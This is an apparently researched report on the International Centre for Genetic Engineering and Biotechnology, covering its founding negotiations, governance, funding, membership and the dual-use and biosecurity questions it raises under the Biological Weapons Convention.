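# The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology as a model for sharing dual-use technology

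## What is the ICGEB, and what makes its subject dual-use?

The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB, or the Centre) is an intergovernmental organisation that does research in the life sciences and trains scientists from its member states, most of them developing countries. It has laboratories, which it calls Components, at its headquarters in Trieste, in north-eastern Italy, and in New Delhi and Cape Town. Twenty-six countries launched it in 1983 by signing a treaty, the Statutes. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) ran it as a project until it became independent in 1994. Its operations still follow the UN's common system, though it is not a UN agency.

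ICGEB's membership page lists 69 member states: 24 in Africa, 13 in Europe, 9 in Asia, 9 in the Middle East, 8 in South America and 6 in Central America and the Caribbean. Another 18 countries have signed the Statutes or are waiting for full membership. The members include China, India, Russia, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan and Cuba, but not the United States, Japan, Germany or Britain. Each member government appoints one governor to a Board, which meets once a year and takes advice from a Scientific Council that includes Nobel laureates, according to ICGEB's *Help us make a difference*.

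The director-general, Lawrence Banks, is a virologist. According to ICGEB's biographical page, *Director-General*, he studies human papillomaviruses, which cause cervical cancer, and has led a laboratory in Trieste since 1990 and the whole organisation since July 2019. He began a second term in July 2024 (ICGEB, 2024). The organisation is small for one backed by 69 governments, roughly the size of a single mid-sized research institute, and is spread over three continents. In May 2023 Banks told the Board that it had 726 staff from 53 countries, 597 of them scientific, and that most of its researchers were under 40, according to Engineering News' *International genetic engineering and biotechnology body holds top level meeting in SA*.

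Those scientists work in some 45 groups on infectious diseases, non-communicable diseases, medical biotechnology, industrial biotechnology and plants. Much of their work is far from alarming. ICGEB's *Global Leadership in Biotechnology* (2026) mentions work in Africa on biofertilisers, biopesticides and hardier crops, alongside vaccine research and genomic surveillance, which means tracking diseases by reading the DNA or RNA of the microbes that cause them. ICGEB (2026) told a visiting Indian minister in November that its work in New Delhi includes ethanol production, carbon capture, genome-edited crops and antibodies against infectious diseases.

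According to ICGEB's *What we do*, the Centre's main activities besides research are fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral scientists, courses and meetings, competitive grants to laboratories in member states, and the transfer of production methods to companies that make medicines and diagnostic tests. The grants come from the Collaborative Research Programme (CRP), which drew a record 847 applications for 2026. ICGEB's *Landmark Board Session Highlights Scientific Growth and Global Expansion* reports that African scientists have received 350 fellowships and 110 CRP grants since the Cape Town Component opened. At that Board session, in May 2026, the Board voted to start the formal process for a fourth Component, in Latin America. The Centre also has formal links with more than 40 national laboratories that it does not run, called Affiliated Centres. Nearly all these figures come from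 the Centre's own publicity, which is probably accurate about counts but unlikely to report failures.

This kind of work is usually called capacity building, which means giving a country the trained people, equipment and institutions to do something for itself. Teaching Senegalese staff to run a vaccine plant builds capacity, or at least starts to, while shipping vaccines to Senegal does not. ICGEB's *Training for African vaccine manufacturing* (2026) describes a course of this kind that the Centre held in November 2026. Ten professionals, from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal, spent five weeks studying licensing, manufacturing standards and risk analysis online, then a week doing laboratory work in Trieste. It was the eighth edition of the programme, which the Centre runs with a network of vaccine manufacturers from developing countries.

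### Skills with two uses

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for making a protein. The genetic code is nearly the same in all living things, so a human gene can work inside a bacterium. Genetic engineers copy a gene or write one from scratch, put it into a cell, and grow that cell in bulk to produce the protein. Newer genome-editing tools also let them change an organism's own DNA at a chosen spot.

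During the bench week in Trieste, the trainees practised making filgrastim, a copy of a human protein. Doctors give the drug to cancer patients to restore their white blood cells. The trainees prepared a fermenter (a tank in which microbes or other cells grow under controlled conditions), seeded it, recovered and processed material from the cells, and tested for leftover cell DNA. Many vaccine makers use much the same steps.

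Very little in those steps is specific to medicine. A vaccine plant and a weapons programme would both need to grow microbes reliably and in quantity. The same goes for reading genomes, which ICGEB teaches in *Hands-on Training on Next-Generation Sequencing and Bioinformatics*, a course in Addis Ababa from 30 November to 11 December 2026. A health laboratory that can sequence a virus can find out which strain is spreading and whether the vaccine still matches it. It can also begin to learn why one strain is worse than another. Scientists make some vaccines by altering a live virus to weaken it, and knowing which change made the virus milder teaches them something about what made it harmful.

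Biotechnology is dual-use, a term for knowledge, materials or equipment that serve peaceful purposes but can also do harm. *Dual-Use Quickscan* gives two examples from published research: yeast strains that turn sugar into opiates, which could supply painkillers or homemade heroin, and the reconstruction of a pandemic virus. The scientists had a legitimate purpose in both cases, and the danger is that somebody else might misuse the results.

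Dual-use is a matter of degree. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* presents a tool from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office that has fifteen yes-or-no questions for researchers about a project. The questions fall into three groups: the characteristics of the organism, the knowledge and technology that go with it, and the likely consequences of misuse. A project on how a dangerous virus spreads would presumably raise many more concerns than one on soil bacteria for bean farmers. A general course in fermentation is harder to classify, because the organism is harmless but the skill is transferable.

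Life scientists have tended not to worry much about misuse of the skill. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a report on a Swiss project with participants from more than 30 academic institutes, records that most of them rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Only one participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and one other had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk. The participants' main reason for rating the risk so low was that the tools had been around for years and only one large case of misuse connected with research had occurred.

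Scientists' reports that they know of no misuse are evidence, but they have limits. Scientists are judging their own trade, few of them would be in a position to notice misuse elsewhere, and a lack of known cases is weak evidence about an event that might be both very rare and very bad. A training centre raises a further problem. One reason that published papers have not produced many amateur weapon-makers may be that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by working beside someone who has it. A week at a fermenter in Trieste is meant to teach that skill.

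### Biosafety and biosecurity

The Centre and its critics often use the terms biosafety and biosecurity, which are easy to confuse. Biosafety means protecting people and the environment from accidental harm by organisms, including genetically modified ones. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, diversion or deliberate misuse of organisms and of biological knowledge. *Novel Dutch Self-Assessment Biosecurity Toolkit to Identify Biorisk Gaps* makes nearly the same distinction, placing containment and accidental release under biosafety, and theft and malicious use under biosecurity.

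The Centre's new Biosafety Level 3 laboratory in Trieste, which the Indian minister toured in November 2026, is a biosafety measure. Level 3, the third of four levels, is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. These laboratories typically have two sets of entry doors, fans that keep air flowing inward, and filters that clean it on the way out. These features protect researchers and the city outside from accidents such as a spill or a torn glove.

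The Swiss scientists had in mind the standard case of a biosecurity failure, the American anthrax attacks of autumn 2001. Somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news offices and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, doors and air filters would not have stopped him, because he was authorised to work in the laboratory.

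The two kinds of protection overlap. A locked freezer prevents both accidents and thefts, and the Swiss participants said that their institutes' strict biosafety rules also covered a good part of biosecurity. This seems true of stored organisms but much less true of knowledge. A trainee who goes home after a fellowship takes no organisms but keeps everything learned, as the fellowship intended, and containment rules don't cover that knowledge. *Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security* counts critical knowledge and research capacity among the "information hazards" that malicious people could use to engineer harmful organisms.

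The present sense of "biosecurity" is also newer than the Centre, whose Statutes were eighteen years old in 2001. The word took on that sense after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters, according to *Microorganisms*, a paper on awareness of biosecurity in microbe collections. The Centre now uses the word itself, as in its March 2026 call for the *Arturo Falaschi Short-term Postdoctoral Fellowships*, which includes fellowships in pathogen detection and biosecurity.

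### The ban on biological weapons and the promise inside it

The main international law on the misuse of biology is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 26 March 1975. In Article I each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment for delivering them. The ban therefore depends on purpose rather than on a list of forbidden microbes, so a government may grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine against it. Peaceful and hostile work share so much that it is hard to see how else anyone could have drafted the ban, but as a result an outsider cannot tell from a fermenter alone whether its owner is breaking the law.

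The BWC also has no independent body to inspect its 189 member states, a gap that *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) calls fatal. The ban on chemical weapons, by contrast, has an organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says that states can consult a country they suspect of breaking the treaty, or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such an investigation. The Soviet Union joined the treaty at the start but ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards.

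For an organisation like the Centre, the most important part of the BWC is Article X, which concerns sharing. In the text reproduced by NTI, a security non-profit in Washington, the parties "undertake to facilitate, and have the right to participate in ..." for the peaceful use of biology. Parties in a position to do so must also help to develop biology further for disease prevention and other peaceful purposes, alone or with other states or international organisations. A second paragraph requires all parties to carry out the Convention without hampering economic or technological development.

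Article X sets no budget or timetable and assigns the work to no organisation. It does not mention the Centre, which did not yet exist. The phrase "fullest possible" is also open to interpretation. Article III forbids the parties to help anyone acquire biological weapons, so a government that refuses to export a fermenter can say it is obeying Article III, while the government that wanted the fermenter can say the refusal violates Article X. States have argued over this for decades. The treaty contains both a ban and a promise to share, and the Centre's daily work is the kind of sharing it promises.

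Governments set up the Centre to spread a technology that can cure disease or cause it, and its members distrust one another. The Centre is worth studying at length to learn what it did about accidents and misuse, and whether either effort worked.

The answer matters in practice to people who design institutions for artificial intelligence. Some of them want an international body that would share AI capability with countries unable to build it themselves. Such a body would face the Centre's problem in a new form, since a model that helps a student with biology or programming may also help an attacker. The two fields have also begun to overlap. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts AI-enabled risks among the biological threats that measures under the BWC now have to cover, and the New Delhi Component already holds workshops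 on artificial intelligence in biology. Still, the comparison could easily mislead, because the Centre taught ten people in a week in Trieste with an instructor in the room, whereas anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, without an instructor.

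## How was the Centre founded, and how did it reach three continents?

Scientists proposed the Centre before any government asked for it. In February 1981 UNIDO brought nine molecular biologists and microbiologists to Vienna to discuss what genetic engineering would mean for developing countries. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technology, was only five years old. Saran Narang, of Canada's National Research Council, argued in a paper for the meeting that people in developing countries knew "little if anything" about the subject. Narang proposed an international centre under the UN that would train scientists, apply genetic engineering to problems particular to developing countries, and do basic research whose results any interested country could use.

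*Basic Ingredients Required for Capability Building in Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology*, by David McConnell, is the fullest account of what followed. McConnell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, advised UNIDO on the project and wanted it to succeed, so this is an insider's account. Over six months, UNIDO's staff and consultants visited 16 countries and found wide support. Their report, *The Establishment of an International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology*, came out in November 1981. According to McConnell, it proposed a director, 30 scientists and 30 technicians, who would train about 100 visiting scientists in five years. Equipment would cost $9.5 million and five years of operation another $29 million. By comparison, private American investors put more than $1 billion into commercial biotechnology in 1983 alone.

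The experts had to explain why the Centre needed a building, since a network of existing laboratories would have been cheaper. They answered that most developing countries had no laboratory that could contribute much to a network, and that leading scientists would not give their time to a weak network. Genetic engineering also drew on many disciplines, from chemical engineering to genetics, and no existing institute in those countries covered them all. McConnell concedes that a network was politically attractive because each government would spend its money at home and control its own research, an argument that persisted.

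Commerce was another reason to hurry. The leader of one UNIDO mission warned of the dangers of growing privatisation in the field.

### Belgrade, 1982

Governments considered the plan in Belgrade from 13 to 17 December 1982. According to UNIDO's *Report* (1983), 28 countries sent delegations and seven more sent observers. Abdus Salam, the Pakistani physicist and Nobel laureate, told them that the 21st century would be the century of applied biology. Salam directed the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, a UN institute that was the closest existing model for the proposed centre. About 2,000 physicists visited it each year, half of them from developing countries, and Italy paid most of its costs, as McConnell notes.

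The delegates agreed on two aims that turned out to conflict. They wanted a centre "of high excellence" as soon as possible. They also thought it "most desirable" to put the centre in a developing country, provided the country met UNIDO's conditions and could offer scientists an attractive environment. These requirements caused much of the trouble over the next sixteen months.

Belgium, Canada, Cuba, India, Pakistan and Thailand offered to host the Centre. Italy and Brazil asked for the questionnaire that UNIDO was preparing for bidders. The meeting set up a Selected Committee of eight scientists to judge the bids. Argentina, China, Hungary, Indonesia, Nigeria, Sweden and Yugoslavia each nominated one, and UNIDO chose the eighth, McConnell, who became chairman.

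### How the committee judged the bids

When the committee set out in March 1983, Canada and Brazil were no longer candidates to host the Centre, and Italy had joined the list. The members spent between five and ten working days in each candidate country, meeting ministers and inspecting laboratories, according to UNIDO's *Report of the Selected Committee* (1983). They assessed each bid under six headings: money, the site, local science, the likely benefit to other developing countries, living conditions for foreign scientists and their families, and the host's commitment. They did not consider the total size of the offers when advising on location, because governments could still negotiate it.

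The most important consideration was whether the place could attract about 50 excellent scientists with international reputations. The table lists the offers in the committee's report and the changes governments announced in Madrid that September, as recorded in UNIDO's *Ministerial-Level Plenipotentiary Meeting on the Establishment of the International Centre* (1983).

| Bidder and site | Offer in the committee's report | Position at Madrid | Committee's verdict |
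|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium (Brussels) | $9.5 million from two regions, which were seeking $27 million more from the national government | $18.5 million from the regions, with national support | Suitable: the strongest science, but no clear national commitment |
| Italy (Trieste) | $19.5 million | $40 million | Suitable: adequate science and deep local commitment |
| Thailand (Salaya, near Bangkok) | About $6 million | $19 million | Suitable: good science, but few scientists |
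| India (Gurgaon, near New Delhi) | $21.5 million, mostly in kind, plus $9.1 million for operation | Equipment money up from $3 million to $8 million | Unsuitable: too little molecular biology nearby |
| Pakistan (Lahore) | $17.2 million in kind, plus $8.2 million for operation | $0.7 million more | Unsuitable: a promising group, but too recent |
| Cuba (Havana) | $8.5 million in land and buildings | Withdrew in favour of India | Unsuitable: one good laboratory with little around it |

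The committee concluded that it was "too early" to put such an institution in India. It admired Indian work on the structure of DNA, but the scientists doing it were in Bangalore, far from the proposed site. Molecular biologists also need a steady supply of enzymes and radioactively labelled chemicals from abroad, which India's import and customs systems could not yet deliver reliably.

Thailand was the only developing country to pass the committee's test, which was hard for any poor country. A place that could already attract 50 leading molecular biologists had little need of the Centre. The members called their criteria "unusually stringent" and admitted that their method had defects. But they had good reason to worry about standards, since a centre that nobody respected would have been useless.

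### Madrid: a treaty without an address

Forty-three countries sent delegations to Madrid in September 1983. Cuba had withdrawn its bid to host the Centre, but Spain, Bulgaria and Tunisia had entered, which left eight candidates. Bulgaria and Tunisia had bid too late for the committee to assess them. Many delegations insisted on a developing country, as the Belgrade meeting had recommended. Others wanted to start from the committee's assessments, and pointed to the money that some candidates had added to their bids.

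A seven-member negotiating group with a Swedish chairman considered three arrangements: a single site, a single site with much stronger links to Affiliated Centres, and two branches, one in a rich country and one in a poor one. UNIDO recorded that the two-branch idea had no general support. The group thought India and Thailand could now host the Centre because they had improved their offers. For India, this reversed the committee's verdict of that May. The group also thought it unwise to waste the generous European offers, and in the end it could not name a site.

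Thailand's delegate was furious and had a statement entered in full in the report, calling the week's work on the site "a complete failure" and blaming delegations that had bypassed the agreed procedure. Thailand had grounds for complaint, because it had passed the assessment set up at the Belgrade meeting, and the negotiators were now treating that assessment as one consideration among several.

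When the ministers took over on 12 September, 13 heads of delegation met for a morning and proposed not to vote, suggesting that the Centre might have units in several countries. Afghanistan's representative objected that the work was too closely connected to divide. The ministers then adopted the Statutes with the seat left blank, and asked a Preparatory Committee of the signatories to settle the location by 31 January 1984. Twenty-five countries signed at the ceremony. The organisers had postponed it, so Venezuela's head of delegation missed it and signed afterwards, making Venezuela the twenty-sixth signatory.

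### Vienna: thirteen votes out of twenty-five

In January 1984 the Preparatory Committee voted for one laboratory in Trieste and one in New Delhi, nearly the same arrangement that had found no general support in Madrid. Tunisia's delegates walked out rather than take responsibility for a vote. The full conference met again in Vienna on 3 and 4 April to decide. According to UNIDO's *Report* (1984) on that meeting, Venezuela suggested a compromise drafted by UNIDO's executive director, but withdrew it after Italy refused to take part in a vote on it. Italy then asked, "without any enthusiasm", for a vote on splitting the Centre between the two cities.

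Thirteen of the 25 delegations present voted for the proposal, including India, Italy, Argentina, Cuba, Mexico and Yugoslavia. Egypt, Pakistan and Sudan voted against it, and Iraq and Nigeria abstained. The other seven, including China, Indonesia and Thailand, did not take part in the vote.

Egypt then objected on legal grounds that only 12 delegations had presented full powers, the formal documents that authorise a diplomat to bind a government. India answered that Egypt had not presented any either. China suggested that those who had the authority could sign a short protocol naming the two cities, without another vote. Ten countries signed it.

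The countries on the losing side had mostly objected to the procedure. Pakistan's representative said he had voted no because of the way the decision was made, and that his government had nothing against New Delhi as a site, which is striking given relations between Pakistan and India. Tunisia withdrew an offer worth $27.2 million, and Thailand announced that it would reconsider its own. Some countries on the losing side are nevertheless members today, including Pakistan and China.

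McConnell thought the result "realistic and constructive", because Trieste satisfied the demand for excellence and New Delhi the demand for a developing country. That is a fair judgement of the diplomacy, but the result is odd given the committee's findings. Half of the Centre went to a city the committee had rejected, while Thailand got nothing and Brussels, which had the best science, was no longer considered. Money and allies probably decided the outcome. Italy had made the largest offer and reserved about $10 million of it for Affiliated Centres in developing countries, which gave other governments a reason to vote for Trieste. India had the backing of Cuba and, among the observers, of the Soviet Union and Poland.

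Under the decision, the other bidders would also receive particular consideration for affiliated status. After three years, the Board could turn some Affiliated Centres into full Components if the science and the money allowed.

### Cuba builds its own

Cuba had accepted defeat graciously. At Madrid its delegate said the country had enough facilities to host the Centre but would not insist on doing so, called India the right choice, and talked of offering a Cuban institute as an affiliate.

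The scientists who rejected Havana had been impressed by its Centre for Biological Research. McConnell called it the best-endowed laboratory the committee visited in the four developing countries, although it had fewer than 50 staff and worked in virtual isolation. Its researchers were extracting interferon, a protein that cells release against viruses, from white blood cells, and were trying to make bacteria produce it. The committee objected that Cuba had too little molecular biology outside that laboratory.

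In 1986 Cuba opened its own institute, the Center for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, in Cubanacán, the Havana district where it had offered the UN 48 hectares. The institute later developed a hepatitis B vaccine and, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Abdala vaccine.

Cuba's success weakens the claim that developing countries needed an international centre to enter the field at all. A determined government with a good medical system and a few well-trained people could do it alone. Few others did, however, and Cuba's rulers could direct money and graduates to a favoured project in a way that most governments could not. The committee may still have been right about Havana, because it had to judge whether the city could quickly attract dozens of foreign scientists, and Cuba's institute relied mainly on Cubans.

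### The countries that stayed away

The industrial countries that signed at Madrid were Italy, Spain, Greece, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia. The countries that led the field did not sign, and UNIDO's records give reasons for some of them.

France and the Netherlands both attended the Belgrade meeting and sent in reservations afterwards, which UNIDO printed. France preferred a light body that would coordinate existing national work, rather than a "heavy centralized institution", but did not rule out joining later. The Dutch government liked the idea of a centre but found this one too ambitious. It wanted more training and information, less fundamental research, and a lower cost. West Germany said only that it could not join the consensus because it had sent an observer. Britain's observer said he could not exclude ways of cooperating. France, the Netherlands and Britain are not on the list of participants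 at Madrid.

Canada's change of mind is probably the most revealing, because the country could afford its own laboratory and decided to have one. Canada had come to Belgrade as a bidder, with six provinces interested in hosting. Nine months later, its representative told the Madrid meeting that his government had reviewed the matter and would build a national biotechnology centre with an "international window" for cooperation.

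Sweden was the most generous of the countries that declined to join. It offered 3 million kronor over three years, on condition that others also contributed. UNIDO recorded its complaints that questions about the Centre's operation remained open, that nobody had studied the alternatives in parallel, and that the Statutes barred institutes in non-member states from affiliating. Sweden also wanted the scientific advisers chosen on merit. Belgium gave no reason for not signing, although it had warned in Belgrade that it would reconsider its bid if the running costs were not guaranteed.

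The United States and Japan are on neither the Belgrade nor the Madrid list, and the records contain no explanation. UNIDO's papers contain no evidence that the two countries were protecting a commercial lead. Cetus, a Californian biotechnology firm, even sent a scientist to both meetings and declared in writing that industry strongly endorsed the Centre. Three of UNIDO's eight experts at Belgrade also worked at American institutions.

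None of the governments that explained themselves mentioned a fear of misuse. They objected to the cost, the scale and the design.

### Hazards and weapons

UNIDO's reports on the meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna record no debate on laboratory accidents or weapons. None of the Selected Committee's six headings dealt with safety. The closest mention is in a Madrid resolution, which invited countries to join so as to promote the "peaceful use" of genetic engineering. In Belgrade, Salam compared the price of an international centre with national defence spending, but only to show how cheap the centre was. Because the reports compress days of talk into a few pages, they may have left out a mention of accidents or weapons, but the subject cannot have been a major issue.

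The risks of genetic engineering were already known, including to people involved in founding the Centre. Molecular biologists had debated its hazards at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and governments had since written safety rules for it. The World Health Organization's delegate in Madrid ran its special programme on safety measures in microbiology. Carl-Göran Hedén, a Swedish microbiologist among UNIDO's experts, had written on defences against biological warfare in the 1960s. Raymond Zilinskas, a UNIDO officer at both Belgrade and Madrid, later co-wrote a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

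That programme was fully under way in secret at the time. After the Belgrade meeting, the Soviet Union asked in writing for a guaranteed mechanism to pass the Centre's results to the participating countries. Most developing countries would have wanted the same thing, and nothing in the record connects the request with weapons. But it shows a problem the founders did not address, that a government with a hidden weapons programme could ask for exactly what an honest one would.

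The most likely explanation for the silence is that the delegates had other worries. Those from developing countries feared missing an industrial revolution, and by the early 1980s many biologists had come to think the initial alarm about recombinant DNA was exaggerated. As a result, the Centre had its purpose, sites and treaty before its members had any recorded discussion of what could go wrong.

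### From two laboratories to three

The Centre now had two sites but did not yet legally exist, because too few countries had ratified the Statutes. UNIDO ran it as a project in the meantime, and ICGEB dates its operation from 1987. According to Bono's *UN Opens Trieste Biotech Lab*, the Trieste laboratory opened with 900 square metres of space just outside the city. Each site was to have 30 scientists, 20 postdoctoral researchers and 40 technicians, so the political compromise roughly doubled the scientific staff proposed in 1981.

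Arturo Falaschi, who had been in Italy's delegation at both Madrid and Vienna, directed the Trieste laboratory. He came from Pavia, which the Selected Committee had identified as the nearest active centre of genetic engineering, 400 kilometres away. Italy dealt with that distance, the main weakness of its bid, partly by bringing him to Trieste.

Funding was a known weakness from the start. The Statutes made contributions voluntary for the first five years, after which the Board could consider charging members a fixed share. UNIDO's executive director, Abd-El Rahman Khane, warned the ministers in Madrid that relying on voluntary contributions could delay the Centre unless substantial sums arrived at the outset. Brazil, Chile, Congo and Guatemala still entered reservations about the financial articles. When delegates in Vienna asked what two sites would cost, Khane could say only that it depended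 mainly on the programmes the Board approved.

The Preparatory Committee was supposed to exist only until the treaty took effect, but this interim period lasted far longer than planned. UNIDO (1989) was still sending out the Committee's conclusions in May 1989. The Statutes entered into force on 3 February 1994, according to the United Nations treaty register's entry for the *Protocol of the Reconvened Plenipotentiary Meeting* (1984). This was thirteen years after the biologists met in Vienna, and the laboratories had by then been working for about seven years without a treaty in force.

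Africa got its first Component in 2007, when the Centre opened its third, in Cape Town. Of the seven African delegations at the 1984 Vienna meeting, only Algeria's had voted for Trieste and New Delhi. Egypt's representative had complained that countries offering money deserved the chance to host part of the Centre. African states are now the largest regional group among the Centre's members.

Latin American governments had wanted to host part of the Centre since the beginning. At Madrid, Argentina offered its national institute as one of the Centre's main nuclei, and five Andean countries said they would look into a regional affiliate. More than four decades later, in May 2026, the Board voted to start the formal process for a Latin American Component but did not choose a country. Governments in the region will now have to bid against one another to host it, as others did for the Centre in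 1983.

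## Who belongs, who pays, and what does the treaty require?

The government that wins the Latin American Component will take on duties set out in the 23 articles of the United Nations' *Statutes of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology* (1983). The certified text is mostly about running a laboratory and does not contain the word "weapon". It creates three organs, describes how members will pay for them, and grants the Centre immunities much like those of the UN.

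### The Board, the Council and the director

The Board of Governors is the highest organ. Every member state, including the three hosts, has one vote, whatever it pays, and the head of UNIDO attends without a vote. The Board decides by consensus where it can, and otherwise by a simple majority of the members present and voting. Appointing the director and approving the work programme and budget require a two-thirds majority. A quorum is more than half the members, so with 69 members, 35 governors could hold a session and 24 of them could pass a budget. If all 69 voted, 24 could block a budget, and Africa has 24 members.

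Governments added the two-thirds rule at Madrid. UNIDO's *Draft Statutes of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology* (1983), which its secretariat finished five weeks before the ministers signed, required only a simple majority for all three. The change probably reassured countries that expected to pay more than most, since a minority could now block a spending plan.

Governments are supposed to choose governors with administrative ability and a scientific background. ICGEB's *Member States* lists the governors and suggests that governments have mostly done so, although six members had no governor in post. Cuba's governor is deputy director of the Havana institute that Cuba built after losing the contest to host the Centre. Pakistan's and Iran's governors run their countries' national institutes for genetic engineering. All three institutes are Affiliated Centres,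 which the Centre may help to finance, so these governors vote on a budget that could benefit their own institutes. This is common in science funding, and it keeps the Board competent. But such governors have little reason to want new conditions on what the Centre shares. None of the governors on the list comes from a defence ministry or an arms control office.

The Council of Scientific Advisers examines the draft programme and budget, reviews the laboratories' work, and advises on senior appointments. It also approves the safety regulations for the Centre's research, under the only clause in the treaty that deals with safety. The clause sets no outside standard for those regulations and covers only the Centre's own research, not the work of Affiliated Centres or of the laboratories to which trainees return. UNIDO's draft had the Council meet twice a year, but the Statutes reduced this to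 once.

The Statutes limited the Council to ten scientists, chosen with regard to geographical balance. In December 1996 the Board voted to enlarge it to fifteen. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 6 (6) and 7 (1) of the Statutes* (1997), ten would come from member countries, including one from each host state, and five could come from any country, on scientific merit. This partly met Sweden's earlier complaint about merit and let the Centre recruit advisers from countries that had not joined. Richard Roberts, a British Nobel laureate who works for an American company, sat on the Council in 2019. ICGEB's *Provisional Programme* (2019) for that year's Board session lists him as presenting the Council's report on the election of the director-general before the governors' vote.

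The Centre seems to have adopted a larger Council without waiting for the treaty amendments to take effect, apparently without objection. An amendment needs the approval of two thirds of all members, and then takes effect only for those that ratify it. An annotated copy of the treaty, ICGEB's *Statutes of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology* (1983), with notes up to 2008, lists the 1996 amendments as not in force. Yet the Council had fifteen members when it met in Trieste in April 2026, according to ICGEB (2026).

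The director serves five years and may serve five more, so Banks will have to leave in 2029. The director appoints the staff, and the Statutes forbid the director and staff to seek or take instructions from any government. Every member also undertakes not to try to influence them. These rules protect the Centre from a large donor that wants jobs or projects for its friends. They also prevent a government worried about a particular trainee from giving the director orders, though it can still give a warning.

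### Who pays

UNIDO's secretariat first proposed to charge members according to national income, as did CERN (the particle physics centre near Geneva) and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. It suggested that the Board might cap the largest share, for example at 25 or 30 per cent. In its example of fifteen imaginary countries, the largest would cover 45 per cent of the budget and the smallest 0.2 per cent if they paid in proportion to their UN contributions. With a flatter scale of four bands, those shares would be 23 per cent and 0.6 per cent.

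Governments at Madrid put off the decision by keeping payments voluntary for the first five years. They specified only that any later scale should take members' UN contributions into account. They also agreed that the treaty would not take effect until at least 24 states, including the host, had ratified it and were satisfied that there was enough money. This condition helps explain the long wait described earlier. India ratified in July 1985 but Italy only in September 1990, and the first formal notices that the treaty should take effect came in December 1992.

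Payments became compulsory after the five years ended. Since 1999 all members have paid by a scale that the Board adopted at its third session, according to the UN Office for South-South Cooperation's *26th session of the ICGEB Board of Governors* (2020). At the third session, in December 1996, the Board also approved a rule that a member owing more than one year's contribution loses its vote, unless the Board decides that the cause was beyond the member's control. This rule belongs to the same unratified package as the larger Council, so on a strict reading a government in debt could keep its vote by never ratifying the rule. The Board releases its conclusions and decisions only on request, so outsiders cannot easily tell which members are behind or whether the Board has ever applied the penalty.

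The Board may set more favourable financial criteria for states on the UN's list of least developed countries, which has included members such as Burundi, Eritrea and Rwanda. Trinidad and Tobago, which is not on that list, secured better terms through a reservation refusing any obligation to pay while the site and the cost were unknown. The reservation is still on the UN's treaty register, more than forty years after governments chose the sites.

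The Statutes require the host state to provide land, buildings, furniture and equipment, and to help with running costs "in the initial years". UNIDO had assumed the same when it approached possible funders in 1983. In practice, the hosts have kept paying beyond those years. The *Financial Regulations of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology* (2015) list "regular contributions from the Host Countries" as a source of income separate from members' assessed contributions. An undated ICGEB flyer names Italy as the main contributor, followed by India and South Africa, but gives no sums.

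The three host governments therefore pay most of the costs of an organisation that 69 governments control. If Italy cut its funding, the treaty would not oblige the other members to make up the difference, and Italy could leave on the same terms as any other member. The hosts' money probably gives them more influence than their three votes do.

Because of this uncertainty, the Centre divides its regular budget into a "core" part, for which the money is secure or very likely, and an "additional" part that it spends only if the money arrives. A supplementary budget holds voluntary contributions, which donors may tie to particular activities. ICGEB reported that external funding passed €13.2 million in 2025, its highest level in recent years. The Gates Foundation, an American charity, has paid for research at all three Components, although the United States is not a member. Outside donors can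 in principle make their grants subject to safety conditions that the Statutes do not impose.

The Centre's external auditor must be the auditor-general of a member state, or someone in an equivalent post, and has free access to the books and records needed for the audit. The treaty gives nobody a comparable right to inspect the laboratories. If the Centre closed with debts, its members would have to cover them in proportion to their contributions. UNIDO's secretariat included this clause but noted that it might not reflect common practice.

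### Who is in and who is out

The UN treaty register's entry for the Centre, *Statuts du Centre international pour le génie génétique et la biotechnologie*, lists 69 parties and 43 signatories. Italy is the only party from the G7, the group of large industrial democracies. The other six (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and Canada) have never signed. China and Russia are the only permanent members of the UN Security Council that belong to the Centre. Its members in the European Union are Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Italy, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia.

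Eight of the 26 original signatories never ratified: Bolivia, Congo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Greece, Indonesia, Mauritania, Spain and Thailand. Spain did not ratify even though it had hosted the signing. Thailand's absence is less surprising, because it had passed the Selected Committee's test but was not chosen as a host. Another ten countries are waiting for full membership, among them Ghana, Nepal, the Philippines and Ukraine. In May 2026 the Board admitted five more to the accession process: Mozambique, Nicaragua, Tajikistan, Uganda and Uzbekistan.

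A member may leave after five years by giving a year's notice, without giving a reason. UNIDO's secretariat wanted the five-year minimum to protect the Centre's early finances. Only two members have left in three decades: Poland at the end of 2017 and Bhutan, which had ratified in 1985, in May 2020. Brazil gave notice in May 2001 but took it back a year later, five days before its membership would have ended. The small number of departures and the growth in membership, which has roughly doubled from 35 states in 1994, suggest that poorer countries think the Centre is worth the fee.

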